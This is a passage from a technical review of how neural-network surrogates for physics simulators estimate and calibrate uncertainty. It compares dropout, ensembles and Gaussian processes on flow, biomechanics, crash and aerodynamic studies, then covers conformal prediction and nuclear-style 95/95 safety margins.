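Zhu and Zabaras introduced this combination for convolutional surrogates and tested it on the flow problem described at the start. They used three sets of permeability fields, built from 50, 500 and 4,225 independent random numbers per field. More numbers gave rougher fields. The network always received a 65 × 65 image, with no information about how many random numbers had been used to build it.

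Rougher fields needed more simulator runs. In one set of tests, a single network trained on 128 runs reached an R² of 0.95 for fields described by 50 random numbers, 0.91 for 500 and 0.83 for 4,225. For the roughest fields, 512 runs raised R² to 0.96. Averaging the 20 networks improved R² in all three problems. Zhu and Zabaras stopped at 20 because the errors for the 500-number fields levelled off as the number of networks approached it. This shows that 20 networks are enough for the average prediction, but not that the spread is accurate.

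They then propagated the 10,000 fields and compared the results with 10,000 simulator runs. At two chosen points, the distributions of pressure and velocity were close to the simulator's even with few training runs, and closer with 512 runs. The match was better for velocity than for pressure. For these plots they first averaged the 20 networks' predictions, so the curves show the spread due to the input but not the disagreement between networks.

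In their coverage check on new fields, the intervals were generally too narrow with little training data and became conservative as the data grew. Agreement was best with 128 runs. They attribute the narrow intervals to the small variation within a small training set. This is awkward for engineers, who need an estimate of model uncertainty most when they have few simulator runs.

### Stress in an artery wall

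*Stochastic Modeling of Inhomogeneities in the Aortic Wall and Uncertainty Quantification* (Ranftl, Rolf-Pissarczyk and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to the aorta, the body's main artery. Elastic fibres in the aortic wall can degrade in patches, which may concentrate stress and cause its layers to separate. The finite-element simulator stretches a one-millimetre cube of tissue by 0.4 mm. Its input is a 20 × 20 map of fibre damage between 0 (healthy) and 1 (fully degraded), and its output is a map of the stress along the direction of pull.

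The study used 10,000 simulator runs, 5,000 for training and validation and 5,000 for testing. Twenty small convolutional networks, trained with the Stein method, predicted the stresses for the 5,000 test maps. The combined distribution is an average over all pairs of map and network.

The predicted stress distribution had the right general shape but was too narrow. The networks smoothed out small-scale variations in stress, and local errors reached 20%. Ranftl and colleagues found this problem in each of the 20 networks, so it was not just an effect of averaging. They think more data alone would probably not solve it, because the networks cannot distinguish fine variations from noise. Because the networks all miss the same peaks, they largely agree with each other. The predicted probability of exceeding a critical stress was also offset from the simulator's.

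The time saved was modest. Generating the training data took about 33 hours and training took 6, compared with 66 hours for the full reference solution. The 5,000 runs used to build the networks would alone have given the standard deviation of the stress at each point to within about 1%, if its distribution is near Gaussian. A surrogate would be more worthwhile for rare events, or when the analysis has to be repeated. Repeating it would make sense here, because the assumed correlation length of the damage, about 0.47 mm, does not come from experiments.

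### Proton dose

Pim and Pryer used dropout in surrogates for proton therapy, which delivers most of its radiation dose near the end of the beam's path. A small change in tissue can shift this dose into healthy organs. The surrogates are fully connected networks that take a few beam and tissue parameters and return a map of the dose.

In a two-dimensional test, the position and thickness of a slab of bone in water were uncertain. The network learned from only 50 simulations. Pim and Pryer drew many inputs, ran each with many dropout masks and split the variance column by column. The variance due to the inputs dominated, and it was largest near the end of the beam and at the boundary between bone and water, where most of the prediction errors also occurred. When they added uncertainty in the beam's angle and energy, with 100 simulations, the input variance still dominated, but the network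 underestimated the dose at the centre of the beam.

In a three-dimensional test with an uncertain beam position, uncertainty from the network was more pronounced near the end of the beam, and uncertainty from the input was more pronounced near the entrance. A simulation took 344 seconds and a network run took 0.027 seconds, so running the network on 10,000 inputs with each of 20 masks would take about an hour and a half.

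The finding that the input part dominates is only as reliable as dropout's estimate of model uncertainty. In Pim and Pryer's one-dimensional tests, the size of the network part depended on how they built the network. It increased steadily as they replaced ordinary layers with dropout layers. The dropout rate mattered less. For one of the two networks they tested, the variance barely changed until the rate reached about 0.67. This does not contradict the formula above, because the weights adapt to the rate during training. A different number of dropout layers might have changed the balance between the input and network parts.

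Dropout does not capture the simulator discrepancy either. Nastos, Komninos and Zarouchas (2023), in *Non-destructive strength prediction of composite laminates utilizing deep learning*, trained a convolutional network on finite-element results to predict the breaking strength of laminates from tests at up to 20% of the maximum load. They used MC dropout to estimate the uncertainty from differences between simulated and experimental data. But every masked version of a network learns from the same simulations, so if the simulator overstates the strength by 10%, all the versions will tend to overstate it too, and the spread of their predictions will not include this error.

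### Ten networks that agreed

Chavare's bumper-beam study directly compares dropout with a deep ensemble. The simulator, an open-source finite-element code, models a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier and returns the movement of 13,882 points at 101 time steps. Only the thicknesses of the beam's two parts vary between runs. Chavare ran the simulator 90 times, trained the surrogate, a transformer with 6.07 million parameters, on 85 runs and kept five for testing.

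He trained one network with learned dropout rates and ten without dropout. For each method, he counted the time steps at which the simulator's result for one point on the front of the beam fell within two standard deviations of the mean. That point moves by about 180 mm at most. The dropout band contained the simulator's result at every time step of all five runs, against a nominal 95%.

| Test run | Dropout error | Dropout band width | Ensemble error | Ensemble band width | Ensemble coverage |
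|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.82% | 14.5 mm | 2.37% | 2.4 mm | 5% |
| 37 | 3.35% | 14.3 mm | 2.50% | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 5 | 4.86% | 12.6 mm | 2.97% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 33 | 4.99% | 14.1 mm | 3.06% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 83 | 5.50% | 15.3 mm | 3.56% | 10.0 mm | 65% |

The errors are for the whole beam. On average, the ensemble's error was 2.89% against 4.50% for dropout, but its coverage was only 42%. The 2.89% is the average of the ten networks' individual errors. By the identity above, the error of their averaged prediction should be lower, so the ensemble's advantage in accuracy is probably larger than reported. Chavare gives the average dropout band as 13.75 mm, although the five widths he lists average 14.2 mm.

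In runs 16 and 37, the ensemble's networks agreed closely but were wrong in the same direction. The band in run 16 reached only about 1.2 mm either side of the mean, so the shared error was typically larger than that. This may not matter to a crash engineer, since 1.2 mm is less than 1% of the peak movement. But the ensemble's stated uncertainty was still far too small, and the spread could not have revealed that.

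The better coverage in the other three runs came largely from one of the ten networks, which happened to train badly and had an error of 6.69%, while the other nine were all near 2.5%. If nine networks agree and one differs by a distance $d$, the standard deviation of the ten is $0.3d$, so one network about 9 mm from the rest is enough to produce a band 11 mm wide. Chavare kept the bad network because occasional failures are part of how ensembles work. Without it, coverage would probably have been much lower. These runs also have a listed thickness of 2.62 to 2.79 mm for one part, above the study's stated limit of 2.6 mm, so the networks may have been extrapolating.

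Full coverage does not show that the dropout band is right either. Across the five runs, the correlation between the band's width and the error is only 0.03. Chavare takes the fact that the widest band goes with the largest error as a sign that the band responds to difficulty, but the narrowest band goes with the third-largest error. For the ensemble the correlation is 0.83, partly because the bad network raises both the width and the error. In these runs, the dropout bands were wide enough to contain the truth, but the ensemble was better at indicating which predictions were worse.

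Five runs are too few to establish how often either method works. The 505 time steps are not independent tests, because the movement barely changes from one step to the next. If the dropout band contained the whole curve in only 55% of crashes, it would still do so in all five runs 5% of the time. Chavare acknowledges the small test set, the single measured point and the two-variable design. He suggests combining ensembles with dropout or adjusting the bands using errors on held-out runs.

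Neither method in this comparison included a separate term for residual error, such as the noise variance used by Zhu and Zabaras or the residual variance used by Tangsali and colleagues. Adding one would widen the ensemble's band without changing its predictions. The next section covers Tangsali and colleagues' comparison of all three of their methods on vehicle aerodynamics.

### Does dropout respond to missing data?

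A good estimate of model uncertainty should grow where there are no training data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, using 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve with one input and leaving a gap in the middle of the range. They compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

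The intervals from the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow near the data and wide in the gap, while the dropout intervals had about the same width everywhere. In a second test, with two inputs, the training data left out a circular region that contained ripples. The dropout variance was constant across the area, although the errors inside the circle were large.

This is probably because the variance formula for dropout depends on the sizes of the contributions $w_i h_i(x)$. In a gap between training points, these contributions are often similar to those on either side, so the variance is similar too.

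More data doesn't always reduce the dropout variance either. Suppose a network with a single weight estimates a constant from $N$ measurements with an average of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 1. With a dropout rate of 0.05 and no other penalty, training gives a weight of 9.5 and a dropout standard deviation of 2.2 for any $N$. A Bayesian calculation with a broad prior gives a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.1 for 100 measurements and 0.01 for 10,000. Learning the dropout rate with $\lambda$ fixed doesn't make the dropout standard deviation shrink with $N$, because the best rate then depends on $\lambda$ and the average but not on $N$. The spread is smaller in a large network because each unit matters less, but a fixed rate still doesn't account for the amount of data.

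In dropout's defence, Djupskås and colleagues tested small networks with a fixed rate of 0.15, and they say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method completely. They also judged the methods mainly by the shape of the uncertainty curves, a criterion that suits Gaussian processes, which typically give smooth curves. Pim and Pryer report that their dropout variance grew when they moved the inputs two standard deviations away from the training average. Moving inputs outwards can increase the activations in a ReLU network, whereas moving them into a gap within the training data need not. However, Djupskås and colleagues saw no marked increase in uncertainty outside the range of their data either.

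They found a partial remedy in pooling dropout networks trained from different random starts. The networks' predictions differed in the gap, and the pooled intervals widened there, much like those of the Bayesian methods. This amounts to a deep ensemble of dropout networks, so it loses the advantage of training only one network.

These results are compatible with Chavare's. His 85 training runs vary only two thicknesses and cover their range almost evenly, so there are no large gaps, and a band of nearly constant width can do well. With dozens of inputs, the training data will have gaps almost everywhere, so a dropout band that contains the true values on test runs drawn from the same ranges may be too narrow for a design in one of those gaps.

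## How is stated uncertainty checked against actual error?

The basic check compares the surrogate's actual errors on held-out simulator runs with its stated uncertainty. Several such tests exist because an uncertainty estimate that is good for one purpose can be useless for another. The held-out errors can also be used to widen intervals that are too narrow. Conformal prediction, which is built on this idea, guarantees that intervals contain the simulator's output at a chosen rate, as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones.

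### What each test measures

| Question | Test | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the intervals the right size? | Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% |
| | Root mean square of the standardised residuals | 1 |
| Is the uncertainty larger where the errors are larger? | Rank correlation | 1 |
| | Area between sparsification curves | 0 |
| Do unfamiliar cases get higher uncertainty? | Detection score (AUROC) | 1 |
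| Does uncertainty grow as fast as error on unfamiliar cases? | Growth ratio | 1 |
| How good is the whole predicted distribution? | Negative log predictive density | As low as possible |

A standardised residual is the error divided by the stated standard deviation. If its root mean square is 3, the errors are typically three times as large as stated. The root mean square and the coverage can both look good even when the stated uncertainty doesn't show which cases have larger errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half the cases and 3 in the other half, and the surrogate states 2.24 for every case. The root mean square is 1 and the 95% intervals cover 93% of cases overall. However, the intervals are more than twice as wide as necessary for the cases with small errors, and they cover only 86% of the cases with large errors.

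Rank correlation measures how well the order of the points by stated uncertainty agrees with their order by error. Sparsification tests the ranking of whole cases. It removes them one by one, starting with the highest stated uncertainty, and plots the error of the rest as a curve. For example, if four predictions have errors of 1%, 2%, 3% and 6%, their root-mean-square error is 3.5%. Removing the 6% case first lowers it to 2.2%, but removing the 3% case first raises it to 3.7%. The test score is the area between this curve and the one obtained by removing the largest errors first. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor changes neither test's result.

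The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case has a higher stated uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The growth ratio is the relative increase in uncertainty divided by the relative increase in error.

Negative log predictive density is, up to a constant, the Gaussian loss used earlier to train a variance output, averaged over held-out cases. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. But it combines the accuracy of the prediction and the quality of the uncertainty in one number, so a bad score can come from either.

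Studies of simulation surrogates often report a single ratio of ensemble spread to error. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) point out that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for reliable forecasts, and they measure coverage instead.

### Three methods on the same cars

Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA ran most of these tests on the Gaussian-process layer, MC dropout with 20 masks, and a deep ensemble of five networks. Their main data set, DrivAerStar, contains simulations of air flow around cars. The surrogates predict pressure and three components of wall shear stress (friction from the air) at every point on the car's surface. The training set for all three had 3,252 fastbacks, which are cars with a sloping rear. The test set had 100 other fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estates.

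Without correction, all three methods gave 95% intervals that were too narrow. On the fastbacks, coverage was 90% for the Gaussian process, 51% for dropout and 68% for the ensemble.

The Gaussian process did best mainly because it has a separate output for residual error. Its model uncertainty was only about a tenth of its total standard deviation. The dropout and ensemble intervals contained model uncertainty alone, so this comparison is weak evidence of which method estimates model uncertainty best. Five networks are also too few for accurate intervals. Even if the simulator's output behaved like the output of a sixth network, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations would contain it only about 85% of the time, because five outputs give a rough estimate of the spread.

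Tangsali and colleagues then rescaled the standard deviations using 100 more fastbacks that they had kept out of training. For each of the four outputs, they multiplied every standard deviation by

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

where $e_i$ is the error at a calibration point and $\sigma_i$ the stated standard deviation. This makes the standardised residuals have a root mean square of 1 on the calibration cars, and it leaves the predictions unchanged.

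| Method | Raw coverage, fastbacks | Multiplier | Rescaled, fastbacks | Rescaled, notchbacks | Rescaled, estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 1.2–1.4 | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| MC dropout | 51.1% | 3.6–5.0 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 68.1% | 2.6–3.4 | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Scaling the intervals by one multiplier per output brought all three methods close to 95% coverage on new fastbacks. The raw intervals were therefore the wrong size, but their relative widths were informative. The rank correlation between error and uncertainty at points on the same fastback was 0.73 for the Gaussian process, 0.56 for dropout and 0.55 for the ensemble. The uncertainty was less useful for deciding which cars to send back to the simulator, and Tangsali and colleagues describe the improvement from using it this way as modest.

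The Gaussian process also had the best negative log predictive density on all three body styles after rescaling, even on the estates, where its coverage was the worst. Unlike coverage, this score rewards narrow intervals at accurate points.

A deep ensemble's spread is a by-product of training, which may be why it needs such a large correction. Greenbury and colleagues trained ensembles with a loss that includes the spread, the continuous ranked probability score. This loss is the members' average absolute error minus half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself. If the true value is 10, two members that both predict 9 score 1, while members at 9 and 11 score 0.5. On four simulated physical systems, these ensembles typically had better coverage than generative models that work in a compressed representation, and they ran much faster.

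### Cars, wings and crashes unlike the calibration cases

Rescaling depends on the calibration cases resembling the new ones. On the estates, the errors in pressure grew much more than the stated uncertainty did:

| Method | Increase in pressure error | Increase in stated uncertainty | Growth ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 24% | 4% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| MC dropout | 18% | 3% | 0.87 | 0.65 |
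| Deep ensemble | 35% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.88 |

A fixed multiplier widens the intervals for fastbacks and estates by the same factor, so it can't change these ratios. The ensemble had the lowest growth ratio but the best coverage on the estates. This is possible because the growth ratio uses the root-mean-square error in pressure, which a few very large errors can dominate, while coverage counts every point in all four outputs equally.

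For the notchbacks, every method had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. This did little harm, since the pressure errors were only 4% to 5% larger than on fastbacks.

Calibration worsened much more under stronger extrapolation. Tangsali and colleagues used AirFRANS, a data set of simulated flow around wing sections. They trained on angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from −2.5° to 12.5°, rescaled the predicted uncertainties on other cases from the same range, and tested up to 2.5° beyond each end. Outside the training range, the root mean square of the standardised residuals rose to 4.7 for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. Dropout may look better only because it was already inaccurate inside the range. Its relative error rose from 18% to 19%, while the Gaussian process's rose from 8.5% to 15%.

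The Gaussian process's model uncertainty was still good at detecting the unfamiliar angles, with an AUROC of 0.91. An engineer could use it to reject such cases, but should not trust the intervals the Gaussian process gives for them.

Difficult cases can also lie well inside the training range. The third data set has 150 simulated vehicle crashes, in which the thicknesses of 33 parts vary by up to 20%. Tangsali and colleagues trained on 135 crashes, rescaled on eight and tested on seven. They looked at how far 185 points around the driver and passenger moved.

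| | MC dropout | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 30.5 mm | 59.5 mm |
| Raw coverage | 46% | 83% |
| Rescaled coverage | 98% | 93% |
| Average standard deviation after rescaling | 32 mm | 50 mm |

The Gaussian process had better raw coverage than dropout, but its errors were twice as large. The rescaled coverage looks good for both, but neither method's stated uncertainty rose with its errors in the two test crashes, out of seven, where the structure's rebound dominated the motion. The Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large in those two as in the other five, but its stated uncertainty was the same. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large, and its stated uncertainty was slightly smaller. Seven crashes are a small test, and the eight used for rescaling had also been used to choose when to stop training, which can make the rescaling multipliers a little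 too small.

### From surface pressure to drag

A car designer usually cares more about the drag than about the pressure at each point. Drag is a weighted sum of pressures and shear stresses over the whole surface, so its uncertainty also depends on the covariances between points. Tangsali and colleagues first computed the standard deviation of the drag from the pointwise variances alone, as if the points were independent. They then computed it from the spread of drag values calculated from complete fields, which keeps the correlations. The second method gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large for the ensemble, depending on the body style, but only about 1.1 times as large for dropout.

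Very weak correlations between points can produce a factor of 15 to 22. If 100,000 points have equal weights and equal variances, and the average correlation between two of them is $\rho$, the factor is $\sqrt{1+99{,}999\rho}$, which reaches 15 when $\rho$ is about 0.002 and 22 when $\rho$ is about 0.005. Two networks whose predicted pressures differ slightly over the whole rear of the car easily produce correlations of this size. Dropout's factor of 1.1 suggests that its fields differ mostly by noise that varies from point to point and cancels in the sum.

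An uncertainty calculation that keeps the correlations is consistent, but its result can still be wrong. Tangsali and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a car's drag uncertainty and its actual drag error. Rescaling the pressure uncertainties to get 95% coverage at the surface points doesn't ensure the same coverage for drag, which is a sum over those points. Drag uncertainty needs its own calibration, using the drag errors of held-out cars.

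### Split conformal prediction

Rescaling by the root mean square gives the right coverage only if the standardised residuals are close to Gaussian. Split conformal prediction drops this assumption. With 99 held-out simulator runs and a 95% target, the steps are:

1. Train the surrogate, and don't change it afterwards.
2. Run it on the inputs of the 99 held-out runs and record the absolute error of each prediction.
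3. Sort the errors and call the 95th smallest $q$.
4. For a new input, report the surrogate's prediction plus or minus $q$.

If the new case and the 99 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the interval contains the simulator's output. Cases are exchangeable when, for example, they are independent draws from one distribution. This argument requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

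For $n$ calibration cases and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the half-width is the $k$-th smallest error, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 18 cases and a 95% target, $k$ is 19, and there is no 19th error. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) sets the half-width to infinity in this situation, so a 95% interval takes at least 19 cases.

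This simple version gives every prediction an interval of the same width. To let the width vary, one divides each calibration error by the surrogate's stated standard deviation, finds $q$ for these ratios, and reports the prediction plus or minus $q\,\sigma(x)$. The guarantee holds even if $\sigma(x)$ is a poor estimate, but the intervals are then wider than necessary. The guarantee applies only to the quantity used for scoring, so if the calibration outputs come from a simulator, the interval covers the simulator's output and does not account for the simulator discrepancy.

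### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. An engineer has only one, and with bad luck its errors are unusually small. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, derive how far the coverage can stray. It follows a beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For a 95% target, this gives:

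| Calibration cases | Error that sets the half-width | Average coverage | One set in 20 has coverage below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th smallest (the largest) | 95% | 85.4% |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 95% | 91.0% |
| 999 | 950th smallest | 95% | 93.8% |

In one example with a 90% target, nearly half of all calibration sets of 100 cases give coverage below 90%, and about one in ten gives less than 86%.

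They propose a different guarantee, in which the user chooses a minimum coverage and the confidence of reaching it. The method then uses the smallest $k$ for which the beta distribution gives at least that confidence. With 100 cases, a minimum coverage of 90% and 95% confidence, the half-width is the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. This raises the average coverage to 95% and, if the errors are Gaussian, widens the intervals by about 19%. A minimum coverage of 95% with the same confidence requires at least 59 cases, and with exactly 59, the half-width is the largest error.

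Using one interval width for all inputs can give too little coverage in difficult regions and too much elsewhere. Calibrating each region separately fixes this but divides the data, so small calibration sets are common even in large studies. With 100 cases spread evenly over five regions, each region has 20, and the largest error in each sets its half-width.

### Drag intervals and surface intervals

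Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, tried conformal prediction on another car data set, DrivAerML, with 400 cars for training and calibration and 50 for testing. For drag, they trained networks to predict the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The intervals between the 5th and 95th percentiles should have had 90% coverage, but coverage averaged 82% over five networks. They then moved each end outwards by an amount calculated from held-out cars, and coverage rose to 88%.

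Each of those five networks was trained on 320 cars and calibrated on the other 80. In a second scheme, Jia and colleagues pooled the held-out errors of all five and applied them to a final network trained on all 400. Coverage on the test cars rose from 84% to 94%, with intervals of about ±4% of the drag. With only 50 test cars, measured coverage varies by about four percentage points by chance, so 88% and 94% are both compatible with 90%.

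They also recalculated the corrections 500 times, each time with 200 cars for calibration and 200 for evaluation. The coverage had a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points with errors from the separate networks and 3.1 with the pooled errors. The theoretical value for sets of this size is about 3.0, so the pooled scheme can't get much steadier. However, the pooled errors come from five slightly different networks, so the exact guarantee no longer applies to the final network.

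Higher coverage didn't always mean a better interval overall. The interval score, another proper scoring rule, is the interval's width plus a penalty for each miss. For 90% intervals, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the interval missed. With the pooled scheme, this score got slightly worse, from 26.2 to 26.8 thousandths, because the intervals' width increased by more than the miss penalties fell.

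Intervals for surface pressure can cover 90% of points overall but fewer than 90% on many individual cars. Jia and colleagues set their intervals using the 90th percentile of the standardised errors, pooled over all points on all calibration cars. Overall coverage was 90.1%, but on 19 of the 50 test cars, fewer than 90% of the points were inside their intervals. Errors at different points on the same car tend to be correlated, so a hundred calibration cars with thousands of points each are still closer to a hundred independent cases than to hundreds of thousands.

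The alternative is to treat each car as one case. For each calibration car, Jia and colleagues found the multiplier that covers 90% of its points, then applied the conformal rule to those multipliers. The share of covered points fell below 90% on only four of the 50 test cars, but the intervals were 13% wider. This version is better for judging individual designs with the surrogate.

### Intervals for quantities calculated from several outputs

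Conformal methods can also account for correlated errors. Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, studied surrogates that predict the energies of groups of atoms. Quantities such as a crystal's stiffness depend on differences between energies, where much of the error cancels. If two energies each have an error of 10 units and the errors have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has an error of 1.4 units. Treating the errors as independent gives 14, which is ten times too large, whereas ignoring correlations in the drag example made the uncertainty too small.

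Their main method replaces separate intervals with an ellipsoid. It scores the error vector $e$ of each calibration case as $\sqrt{e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e}$, where $\Sigma$ is the predicted covariance matrix, and finds $q$ for this score as before. If the true vector lies in the ellipsoid, any weighted sum of its components, with weights $w$, lies within $q\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}$ of the predicted sum, so a single calibration covers every weighted sum.

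In tests on silicon crystals, separate intervals for each output had too little coverage or took up too much volume, while the ellipsoids reflected that related quantities were nearly equal. The surrogate in these tests was a Gaussian process, which supplies $\Sigma$ directly. With a neural network, $\Sigma$ could come from an ensemble, but this would require either more members than outputs or a further assumption about the covariance. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) also constructs conformal sets for transformed outputs.

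Covering all the weighted sums at once widens the interval for each. With 100 Gaussian outputs and a 95% target, $q$ is about 11, while a single weighted sum needs only 1.96. When the engineer knows in advance which quantity matters, it is more efficient to calculate it for every calibration case and apply the ordinary one-dimensional method to its errors. Fisher and colleagues also warn that approximations in calculating the final quantity from energies can undermine the guarantee.

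### When the inputs are noisy

A surrogate that receives sensor readings needs calibration inputs with the same noise as those readings, and its errors must be measured against the output at the true input. With a simulator, this takes no extra runs. One can add noise to the held-out inputs, as in the earlier check for double counting, and compare the surrogate's predictions with the stored simulator outputs.

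The straight-line example from the section on training shows what goes wrong otherwise. The surrogate learned $s(x)=\beta x$ from clean inputs with a residual error variance of $0.05\beta^2$, and the sensor noise has variance 1. The table gives the coverage on new noisy readings, assuming Gaussian errors and a large calibration set.

| Input to the surrogate in calibration | Output used for scoring | Half-width | Actual coverage |
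|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Simulator at the clean input | $0.44\beta$ | 33% |
| Noisy | Simulator rerun at the noisy input | $0.44\beta$ | 33% |
| Noisy | Simulator at the true input | $2.01\beta$ | 95% |
| Noisy | Measured output with noise variance $\beta^2$ | $2.81\beta$ | 99% |

In the second row, the surrogate and the simulator receive the same wrong input, so comparing their outputs does not reveal the input error. The intervals in the last row cover the true value often enough but are wider than necessary. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports the same problem with real networks, where calibrating against noisy outputs gave too much coverage and very wide intervals.

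Adding a propagated variance to an interval calibrated in the third way would count the noise twice, but propagation is still useful for setting the relative widths. Each calibration error can be divided by a standard deviation that combines the propagated uncertainty for that input with an estimate of the residual error. The interval is then wider where the output is steep, and the conformal step corrects the overall size. When a better sensor arrives, the same held-out runs can be reused with the new noise level. However, making ten noisy copies of each run still gives only 99 independent cases, just as many points on one car still count as one car.

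Few surrogate studies have tested this. The blood-clot study described earlier did, and recalibrating with the right noise restored the intended coverage. *FlowReconBench* (2026) compares methods that reconstruct a flow from a few sensors, and it includes tests with sensor noise and recalibrates the intervals. Outside surrogate modelling, *Conformal Prediction for Astronomy Data with Measurement Error* (2024) checks coverage on simulated data with errors modelled on real mass and radius measurements.

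Matching the noise is also not enough if the distribution of the true inputs changes. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, considers cheap air-quality sensors calibrated against an accurate reference instrument. Even if a sensor responds to pollution as before, the same reading can correspond to a different average pollution level in a new season. In the straight-line example, a reading of 5 comes from a true input of 4 on average when the true inputs have mean 0, and from 6 when they have mean 10.

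The standard correction is to weight the calibration cases. Suppose half of them come from hot days and half from cold days, but 90% of the days on which the model is used are hot. Counting each hot-day error 1.8 times and each cold-day error 0.2 times makes the calibration set representative again. The coverage guarantee then holds if the weights are exactly right. Choi's method estimates weights for changes in weather and pollution levels, using only sensor readings and weather data from the new period. It assumes that the sensor's response at a given pollution level and weather condition stays the same.

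When Choi constructed the shift to satisfy this assumption, the method improved coverage on real air-quality data but made the intervals longer. Coverage fell well short of the target when the intervals were carried over from spring to autumn or from one year to the next. Sensor ageing or an unmeasured influence could break the assumption, and this may not be detectable from the new readings alone.

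## How do safety-critical fields judge these estimates?

Engineers in safety-critical fields compare the stated uncertainty with the margin, which is the distance between the predicted value and a limit that the real value must not cross. The uncertainty must be smaller than the margin and include every error that matters. A surrogate makes the uncertainty much faster to calculate, but it adds its own error, which analysts often leave out.

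### Margins

In an invented example, a simulator predicts the peak temperature of a metal part during an accident, and the part fails above 1,200 °C. Over the uncertain inputs, the simulator's outputs are Gaussian with a mean of 1,000 °C and a standard deviation of 50 °C. The margin between the mean and the failure temperature is 200 °C. The uncertainty, measured from the mean to the 95th percentile, is 82 °C, so the margin is 2.4 times the uncertainty. US weapons laboratories turned this ratio into a formal method in the late 1990s, after test bans ended full-scale tests.

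Suppose a surrogate produced these figures and has a residual error with a standard deviation of 50 °C, independent of the input error. The total standard deviation is then 71 °C, and the ratio falls to 1.7.

Nuclear engineers call their version of this approach "best estimate plus uncertainty". Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, trace it to the late 1980s and note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has accepted it. They list five sources of uncertainty: inputs, measurements, numerical error, missing physics, and the replacement of the simulator by a surrogate. Most nuclear studies that used a machine-learning surrogate left out the last source, especially when the surrogate was a neural network. Studies with Gaussian processes, which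 return a variance directly, were the exception.

### Why 59 runs are enough

A common nuclear criterion is the 95/95 limit, a value that at least 95% of the possible outputs stay below, with 95% confidence. To get one, an analyst can draw 59 random sets of inputs, run the simulator on each and take the highest output.

The proof is short. Let $q$ be the true 95th percentile of the output, which nobody knows. Each random run has a 95% chance of landing below $q$, so all $n$ independent runs land below it with probability $0.95^n$. In every other case, the highest output is at least $q$ and is therefore a valid limit. The confidence is

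$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

The confidence is 94.9% with 58 runs and 95.2% with 59. The method, usually named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, works for any number of uncertain inputs and any continuous output distribution. The conformal guarantee of Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues requires at least 59 held-out cases by the same calculation, with surrogate errors in place of simulator outputs.

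The limit is usually higher than the true 95th percentile. In the temperature example, the highest of 59 runs averages about 1,115 °C, while the true 95th percentile is 1,082 °C. More runs reduce the excess. With 93 runs, the second-highest output is also a valid 95/95 limit, and it averages about 1,105 °C.

The 93-run version can also handle one crashed run. Dropping that run can break the guarantee, because simulators may crash more often under dangerous conditions. If the analyst instead counts the crashed run as the highest output, the highest completed run becomes the second-highest of 93 and is still a valid limit.

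### When the runs come from a surrogate

If the 59 runs come from a surrogate, the limit holds for the surrogate's outputs and may not hold for the simulator's. If the surrogate in the temperature example always predicts temperatures 30 °C too low, the highest of 59 surrogate runs exceeds the simulator's 95th percentile with a probability of 52% instead of 95%.

More surrogate runs make this worse. With a million runs, the estimated 95th percentile settles at 1,052 °C, but about 15% of the simulator's outputs are higher than that, and the confidence that the limit is valid is practically zero. The small sample gave a limit above the surrogate's own 95th percentile, which offset part of the surrogate's bias.

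One repair is to add a limit on the residual error. The analyst finds a temperature $U$ that 97.5% of the surrogate's outputs stay below, and an error $E$ such that the simulator exceeds the surrogate by more than $E$ for at most 2.5% of inputs. The simulator then stays below $U + E$ for at least 95% of inputs. The surrogate is fast enough to estimate $U$ almost exactly. For $E$, the analyst takes the largest residual error in $n$ new simulator runs. By the argument above, 95% confidence requires $0.975^n \le 0.05$, which means at least 119 runs.

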